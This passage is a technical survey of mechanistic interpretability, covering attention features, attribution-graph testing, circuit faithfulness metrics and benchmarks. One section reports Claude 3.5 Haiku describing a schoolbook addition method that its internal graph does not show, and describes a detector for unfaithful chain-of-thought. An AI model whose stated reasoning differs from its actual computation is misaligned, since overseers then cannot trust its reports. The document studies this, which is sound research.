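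Kamath and colleagues can list negative pairs at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku where such pairs matter. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 per cent of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The country's query vector pointed away from the keys of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and was neutral towards others (+0.01). The foreign city's score alone therefore explains little of the head's attention to it.

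### Behaviours and heads that don't match

A single head can also do several things. Luger and colleagues found one that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and a line break to the previous one. Its attributions for years looked simple, but when the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that no attribution for a single example had revealed.

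One behaviour may be spread over several attention heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using features that move between positions. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads, but presented the work as preliminary. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of this in a real language model.

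### Sparse replacements for attention

If heads are the wrong units, a sparse model of the attention layer might supply better ones, as transcoders do for MLPs. Luger and colleagues compare three such methods.

| Method | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|
| SAE on the attention output | The original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
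| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | New QK parts, shared by groups of features |

In all three, each feature writes in a single direction. This can separate a head's unrelated functions and bring together a function that several heads share. But a behaviour that needs many directions, such as copying any word, is split into many features.

Only Lorsa learns new attention patterns. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), it replaces a layer's heads with many more, smaller ones, only a few of which are active at each token. Its QK parts still have many dimensions and are hard to read. Jermyn and colleagues tried to build patterns from simpler units, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, but could not closely match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction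 features accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia's public tracing tool can now produce graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder and Lorsa nodes. The replacement models come from a group called OpenMOSS. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the combined replacement matches the model, so a user would have to check the error nodes of each graph.

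The clearest numerical gain comes from changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then used cross-layer transcoders to build graphs for both versions. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. That leaves far fewer attention choices to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answer through different heads.

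## Testing a graph by intervening in the model

An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the local replacement model can match every activation on its prompt while using a different mechanism. To check the mechanism, researchers change some features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

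Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which the true mechanism is known. A small network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these two features for each input. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single vector p, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on p and outputs p. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaces three, but the network itself does not treat p differently from other inputs.

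The extra feature gives the right output on p but wrongly predicts the effects of changing p. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the activation falls to 0.5, and all three outputs fall unless other features compensate. In the network, only the first output changes. A graph traced on p would therefore connect x₁ to two outputs it doesn't affect.

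Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network that determines whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The trained transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph would show one step instead of the network's two.

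The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it rises only a little when a feature that is already active also writes to another layer. Concatenating two decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 1.41, whereas the penalty would count a second active feature in full.

Olah suggests training transcoders to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature in the toy example, but he presents the work as very preliminary. For now, researchers have to test each mechanism after tracing it.

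### Constrained patching

The usual test comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who call it constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a group of features, a factor by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
3. In each layer of the range, add the resulting change in the features' contributions to the stored MLP output.
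4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in this range fixed at the new values and the attention patterns fixed at the old ones. Compute the later MLPs as usual.
5. Compare the changes in later features and in the output with the graph's predictions.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and adds (2, 0) to a layer's MLP output. Multiplying the activation by a factor of −1 makes the feature add (−2, 0) instead, so the output changes by (−4, 0), twice the change from ablating the feature to zero.

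Fixing the range prevents double counting. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to that of layer 3, and that in the original model layer 3 copies the output of layer 2. Subtracting 1 from each layer's output during an ordinary run to remove the feature would reduce layer 2's output to 0. Layer 3 would then also compute 0, and subtracting 1 would leave −1. With constrained patching, both outputs are 0.

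The drawback is that nothing inside the range can respond to the change. An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes them. It also tests individual connections less precisely.

Part of an intervention's result is nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, which raises the logit of a token. If the fixed range extends up to B and the attention patterns are frozen, the effect of A on B follows from the same vectors that defined the edge, so seeing B weaken when A does barely tests the graph. The effects on C and the token are informative because they depend on MLPs that the experimenter has left free to respond. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, treats the effect on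 the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Choices that make a test easier to pass

The factor is one of several other choices that affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples, because setting features to zero didn't change the output enough. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say A in second place" group had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 and a visible one at −5. This group contained a single feature, while the corresponding group for D contained six. The team suspects it has to overcompensate because such perturbations capture only part of each mechanism. But a large factor can push the model into a state it would never reach on ordinary text.

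Researchers usually change whole supernodes. If suppressing six features together has the predicted effect, we know that the group matters, but not that each feature does or that the individual edge weights are right.

For each group in the acronym example, the team chose the layer range with the largest effect on the logit. Choosing the range this way makes a positive result more likely than fixing it in advance, but a graph can help justify the choice. The features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later, so their effect should level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13 and shrink once the range includes those features. The team tested this by varying the end of the range.

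Freezing attention during an intervention also makes the test easier to pass, because the test then leaves out the same changes in attention as the graph. So agreement between the two can't show how the model would behave if its attention could change.

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, as a precaution against drawing the groups to fit the results.

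### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check what every feature responds to. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of paths, which differ in precision.

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Intermediate feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | 6 and 9 as last digits | Ends in 5 |
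| Magnitude | About 36; about 60 | About 36 plus about 60 | About 92 |

One path gives "about 92" and the other gives "ends in 5", and the model needs both to get 95. The intermediate features work like entries in an addition table, and the model needs them because of its architecture.

A feature computes a sum of its inputs and is active if this exceeds a threshold. When information about two numbers a and b arrives separately, the pre-activation has the form h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). It follows that

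h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4). A feature for "sum = 5" has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, which means that the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. No single thresholded sum can detect a total of 5 and nothing else. A feature for one particular pair of digits avoids the problem, and a later feature for sums ending in 5 can then collect several such pairs, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Ameisen and colleagues found connections of this kind in the transcoder's fixed weights across addition prompts.

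To test the paths, the team set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes weakened the magnitude path but left the last-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

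The new answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the 9 in the tens place. It looks as if the model added the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the 98.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Haiku had to predict the year. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the new feature's label implied. Suppressing a feature can change an answer for many reasons, but a substitution is unlikely to produce the expected digit by accident.

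### Texas and planned rhymes

Swapping features is also the strongest test of the Dallas example, which Arora and colleagues traced in neurons. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "capital" activates "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" through a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

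Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed each group of features. Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Without "say a capital", it no longer named a capital at all.

They then traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the new answer must have come from the inserted features. This shows that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came through this step rather than the shortcut. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed stronger activations.

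In the rhyming example, the effect appears several words after the intervention. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the last word only when it got there.

They suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. The change affected the final word only when made at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the final one. In the graph for the word "like", they promote features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose a transition that fits "habit". When the team activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with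 the intended word in 70 per cent of cases.

This is strong evidence that Haiku can write towards a word chosen in advance. But the team intervened strongly on the features for "rabbit" and "green", and it found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied. In the other half, Haiku may not plan, or it may plan words for which the transcoder has no features.

### Planning in open models of different sizes

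Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They require a planning feature to meet two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and it must shape the text before that word so that the word will fit (backward planning). Decoding a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, since a model may contain information that it never uses.

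Their simplest task is choosing between "a" and "an" before a word the model hasn't yet written, as in the "accountant" example. All five models were right on more than 80 per cent of the prompts that need "a", the more common article, but their accuracy varied on prompts that need "an".

| Parameters | Prompts that need "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active |
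| 4 and 8 billion | More often right as size increases | Far fewer active when the model is wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% right | Many active whether right or wrong |

To test these features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that need "a". Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

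The pair also ran a control with randomly chosen features. Setting these to zero sometimes hurt performance, but multiplying them never improved it. Without this comparison, it would be unclear whether the effects were specific to the planning features or whether any large change would have similar effects.

To test longer-range planning, they used 985 opening lines of rhyming couplets on 43 topics. The largest model completed about 60 per cent with an exact rhyme and 80 per cent with at least a matching vowel. They then multiplied the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features for a sound from another couplet at seven times their activation. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, or up to 60 per cent if a matching vowel is enough.

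To test for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of the second line, one written with the intervention and one without, and removed the last word from each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme after each version. If the intervention had prepared the line for the new rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more easily after the version written with the intervention. It was about equally successful with both.

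The graphs suggest that this happens because, near the end of the second line, features for this position make the model attend back to the first line and fetch the rhyme, by which point most of the second line is already written. In some couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific upcoming word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features during simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "in the night", but few outputs made sense and both contained the word and prepared for it.

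These smaller models therefore don't plan as Haiku does, at least on this test. The difference may come from the models' size, their training or the choice of transcoders, which also differed. The method for finding rhyme features missed some of them, so Hanna and Ameisen may have changed only part of the mechanism.

### Agreement across many features

The cases so far tested hand-picked connections. To see how well graphs predict effects in general, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They fixed MLP outputs from the ablated feature's layer to two layers later, then compared the relative change in each downstream feature with the pair's influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72.

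A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. A value of 0.72 means that features with more influence in the graph usually have larger effects in the model, with many exceptions. It doesn't show whether the effects have the right size, or the right sign, since the comparison used absolute values. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, because direct effects within the fixed range hardly test the graph.

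The team also measured mechanistic faithfulness more broadly in the 18-layer model. They made the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and recorded how the residual stream changed at each later layer. If the two models use the same mechanism, the residual stream should change in the same way in both. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In the more detailed results, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

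Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart, and even after the best rescaling of one to fit the other, 36 per cent of the squared length remains unexplained. The disagreement grows from layer to layer. The directions drift apart gradually, but the sizes can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause this. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems, so the shortcuts of cross-layer transcoders can't be the only cause.

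The case studies often succeeded despite such an inaccurate replacement model because their tests were much less demanding than predicting how much one feature changes another ten layers later. The tests were mostly of whether a large change to a group of features would move another group or the answer in the expected direction, and they used layers where the effect was strong.

A researcher who gets the expected results can therefore claim that a group of features influences the answer on that prompt in the stated direction. If a swap also produces the specific answer that the graph implies, as with Sacramento, that result supports the claim that the group represents an intermediate step. A longer chain from A through B to C needs a test at each step. Changing B alone should change C, and A should have much less effect on C when B is held at its normal value. Passing these tests does not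 show that the graph is complete.

The published cases also don't show how often the method works. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

### Comparing a graph with stated reasoning

Researchers could use tested graphs to check a model's account of its own reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same last-digit and magnitude paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

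Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect such mismatches automatically. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

1. In each written sentence, select a few tokens at which the model was uncertain and whose replacement changes what follows.
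2. Trace a small transcoder graph restricted to these tokens, and let a neural network compress it into a vector.
3. Represent the same sentence by a second vector, the average of the model's activations at a middle layer.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector, and compute a distance between the graphs.
5. Label the reasoning unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

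Restricting which tokens are traced matters because tracing every position in a long chain of thought takes too much memory. An earlier circuit-based detector ran out of memory on two of the four question sets. The table compares CIE-Scorer with a language model that judged the written reasoning against a rubric. Each entry gives accuracy and then the F1 score, both in per cent. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

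| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| Factual | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| Biology | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer did better throughout, but its gain in F1 on logic was only 1.4 points, and it still misjudged between 22 and 31 per cent of cases. It also needed training examples labelled by people. When Shen and colleagues trained it on one set and tested it on another, performance usually fell sharply if either set was the mathematical one.

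The labels are a more basic problem, because nobody knows what the model actually computed. Annotators judged faithfulness from observable signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen, so the detector may have learned to recognise reasoning that looks unfaithful to people. Shen and colleagues also didn't intervene on the features in their graphs. To check a single flagged answer, a researcher could suppress the features behind a written step and see whether the answer changes.

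## Scoring a circuit, and what the scores miss

Constrained patching tests one mechanism at a time. To score a whole circuit, or to compare methods for finding circuits, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends on how they ablate as well as on the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Arora and colleagues use a common set of normalised formulas. Let m(M) be the value of the metric, such as the logit difference, for the intact model. Let m(C) be its value when only the circuit C is left, and m(∅) its value when every candidate node is ablated. Then

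faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone. The faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the model, with the circuit itself ablated:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If ablating the circuit leaves a logit difference of 1.2, the completeness score is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Lower is better here, because ablating a perfect circuit removes the whole behaviour and gives a score of 0. A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If either of two redundant routes is enough for the right answer, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the same as for an empty circuit.

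Minimality concerns whether the circuit needs all its nodes. Wang and colleagues, who traced the indirect-object circuit, scored each node v by how much its removal matters after they had removed some set K of other nodes:

minimality of v = |m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|, for the K that makes this largest

The set K accounts for backups. In the example, removing v alone might lower the logit difference only from 3.3 to 3.2. But if removing v's backup first leaves 3.1, and then removing v lowers it to 1.7, v has a score of 1.4 and belongs in the circuit. A large circuit has too many possible sets K to try them all, so researchers often count nodes or edges instead of measuring minimality directly.

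A faithfulness above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, usually because it lacks parts that work against that answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, on sentences with a temporarily ambiguous structure. That circuit describes the model less accurately than one that scores 0.8. Adding more features brought the score slowly towards 1, though not at every step.

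### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) raised the main criticism of these scores in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what to replace activations with; which token positions to ablate; whether to remove a signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

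The replacement value determines how much of the task the circuit must do itself. Mean activations and activations resampled from another prompt keep what the prompts share, so if every prompt calls for a name, the circuit only has to pick the right one. With zeros, it may also have to establish that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task on which the circuit is tested, so the best circuit depends on the ablation.

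The replacement also sets the baseline, m(∅). Elimadi uses counterfactual prompts with the two names swapped, on which the model favours the other name. If m(∅) is then −4.0, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.3 scores 7.3/8.0 = 0.91 instead of 0.8, and a circuit that favours neither name scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline when they reported 87 per cent for their circuit. By their formula, the circuit in the example scores 3.3/4.0, or about 0.83.

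The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges can matter just as much. Suppose a circuit consists of the edges A→B and B→C. Ablating all other nodes leaves any direct connection from A to C in place, even though it isn't part of the circuit, while ablating all other edges removes it. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

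The score also depends on whether the metric is averaged over prompts before or after dividing. Arora and colleagues average first. Suppose the baseline is 0, and that on one prompt the model and the circuit both have a logit difference of 6, while on another the model has 0.5 and the circuit 1.5. Averaging first gives 3.75/3.25 = 1.15. Dividing first gives 1 and 3, with an average of 2, because prompts where the model's logit difference is close to 0 get too much weight. With either method, opposite errors can cancel. A circuit with logit differences of 0 and 8 on two prompts where the model has 4 gets a perfect score.

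Researchers still don't agree on which ablation to use when scoring a circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues' finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit therefore reports six checks with matched baselines instead of a single score.

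### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With a benchmark, researchers can at least use the same test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025). Its circuit section covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

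A discovery method usually ranks edges and leaves the cut-off to the user. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness f at several circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. If k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit,

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

both from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice, the benchmark approximates both areas from a few sizes. In this made-up comparison, the two measures disagree about which method is better:

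| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10–50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50–100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| CMD | 0.25 | 0.05 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. CMD is therefore the relevant score for someone tracing a circuit to understand a model. The paper also explains that, to compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark counts a node as all its outgoing edges, and one of the 768 coordinates of a node's output in GPT-2 small as 1/768 of those edges.

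*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly give large negative scores to harmful components. The benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD, so these components are included in the circuit and lower its faithfulness. But a circuit with too many harmful components does misrepresent the model, so the problem lies more with the rule for choosing edges than with the distance measure.

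On the original benchmark, EAP-IG had the best results for most models and tasks. The 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on them. Nikankin and colleagues used an optimiser that chooses edges by EAP-IG score. For CMD, they also required a minimum share of edges with positive scores. For CPR, they added a filter that recomputes the scores on resampled data and drops edges whose scores are unreliable.

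| Task and model | CMD, before → after | CPR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.0308 → 0.0294 | 2.49 → 2.51 |
| Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.0374 → 0.0370 | 2.27 → 2.51 |
| Indirect object, Gemma 2 2B | 0.0658 → 0.0760 | 5.62 → 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1846 → 0.1820 | 1.06 → 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | 0.0880 → 0.0907 | 1.88 → 1.91 |
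| Science, Gemma 2 2B | 0.0458 → 0.0451 | 1.91 → 1.89 |

Each measure improved in four of six cases, mostly by a small amount. The CPR of 5.62 means that the circuits' average faithfulness was 5.62, so they behaved very differently from the full model. The filter also shows how much the two goals conflict. On validation data for Qwen and the indirect-object task, using the filter alone raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285.

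Another entry, *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), combines three variants of EAP with a method that learns which edges to keep, and reports the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark, based on CMD for Llama 3.1. That result puts RelP ahead of other ways of scoring nodes or edges, but not necessarily ahead of the combined method.

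Comparing models by the area under the faithfulness curve can lead to the wrong choice if the goal is a highly faithful circuit. Elimadi's copy of GPT-2 small needed 16,000 edges to reach 95 per cent faithfulness on the indirect-object task. A second copy, trained to withstand small harmful changes to its token embeddings, needed only 2,000, even though its area was smaller (0.60 against 0.87).

### Models with known circuits

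Neither area measure shows whether a circuit is the one the model uses, because nobody knows the true circuit of a pretrained model. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using small transformers trained to have known circuits. Training makes chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm and penalizes any effect that other components have on the output. However, these models may be tidier than a language model.

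Even when a circuit is known, someone has to decide which edges belong to it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to convert InterpBench's circuits from nodes to edges. For one task, the benchmark listed 30 edges, but it took 587 edges to reproduce what the listed nodes do in a normal run.

After conversion, the ten built-in circuits gave the same answers as their full models on at least 97 per cent of held-out cases. Discovery methods had mixed success at matching this. On one task, EAP circuits agreed with the model only 26 per cent of the time on average, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size always agreed with it. The published circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer attention-only model, which researchers found by hand, agreed with its model on only 34 per cent of cases.

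### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They measured faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the intact model's, where a smaller divergence means higher faithfulness. On 100 other prompts, they measured held-out behaviour, which is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, the task of completing "from 1517 to 15", they instead counted how often the circuit named a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with worse held-out behaviour has the higher faithfulness.

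To separate scoring from discovery, they first made variants of known or published circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75 per cent of them with components from outside the circuit. They then repeated the comparison with circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They always measured held-out behaviour with resampled activations, but calculated faithfulness with three kinds of replacement. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four tasks with published circuits. The lower four rows combine these tasks.

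| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

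For Greater-Than with zeros, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness was slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit's held-out behaviour was on average 25.5 percentage points worse than the other circuit's.

Replacing KL divergence with another metric didn't solve the problem. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of all pairs of discovered circuits, probability difference 17.6 per cent and logit difference 16.4 per cent. All three sometimes misranked the same pair, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

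Geng and colleagues attribute misleading circuit scores to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit can get a high score because it performs well under those conditions.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose behaviour differed by at least half a percentage point and which remained misranked on held-out prompts. They then restored some of the replaced connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. In 96 of the 100 cases, this reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They had divided the connections into groups, each typically the inputs to a single component, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough.

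### How strong this evidence is

Most of the ranking errors under resampling were small. Among discovered circuits for the four published tasks, 959 of 5,316 pairs were misranked, but the median loss was only 0.67 percentage points. Most of these tasks have 100 test prompts with three replacement prompts each, so 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. With different test prompts, many of the circuits that scored worse could score the same or better. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs, under 1 per cent, had a loss of 5 points or more. KL divergence and agreement also measure different things, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer and a large change can leave a clear answer the same.

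The results for mean and zero replacement have another weakness. Held-out behaviour is measured under resampling, since a circuit can't run without something in place of the rest of the model. The 53.4 per cent for Greater-Than therefore shows that scores with zeros often contradict behaviour with resampled activations, but it doesn't by itself show which is closer to the mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

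The InterpBench models help here because their circuits are known. Together, the ten tasks give 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited one.

| Replacement | Misranked | Misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 50 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Mean | 84 (4.7%) | 1 |
| Zero | 539 (30.5%) | 364 |

The known circuits all agree with their models at least 97 per cent of the time, so no edited circuit can beat them by 5 points. In each of the 364 cases, zero replacement must therefore have scored a damaged circuit higher than the real one. This is strong evidence against choosing circuits by their zero-replacement scores, at least in models of this kind. Resampling produced no serious mistakes of this sort.

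The restoration experiment's result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence for context distortion than it appears. The experiment allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and many of the pairs were close to begin with. Geng and colleagues didn't check how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit should have computed itself. Still, the same restoration had to work on held-out prompts, so chance differences between prompts are unlikely to explain most of the reversals.

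### A protocol for scoring a circuit

The following procedure avoids most of these problems, and for a small model it takes little compute.

1. Use separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing between them and reporting the final score. Decide on the metric and the ablation before looking at the last set.
2. Score the circuit with both resampled and mean activations, and ablate edges if the claim is about edges. If two circuits change places when the replacement changes, the scores don't show which is better.
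3. Report completeness as well as faithfulness, and show the spread across prompts. To compare two circuits, draw new samples from the test prompts many times, always scoring both circuits on the same sample, and see how often the better one stays ahead.
4. Score random circuits with the same number of edges, and edited versions of the circuit itself. Many random circuits won't even connect the input to the output, so beating them proves little.
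5. Test the claims about the circuit statistically.

The published indirect-object circuit, which has 963 edges in the version Geng and colleagues used, agreed with the model on 99.0 per cent of held-out cases. Swapping one edge left average agreement at 99.0 per cent, while swapping 5 per cent of the edges lowered it to 94.7 per cent and swapping 20 per cent lowered it to 66.2 per cent. A high score is therefore evidence for most of this circuit, but not for any particular edge.

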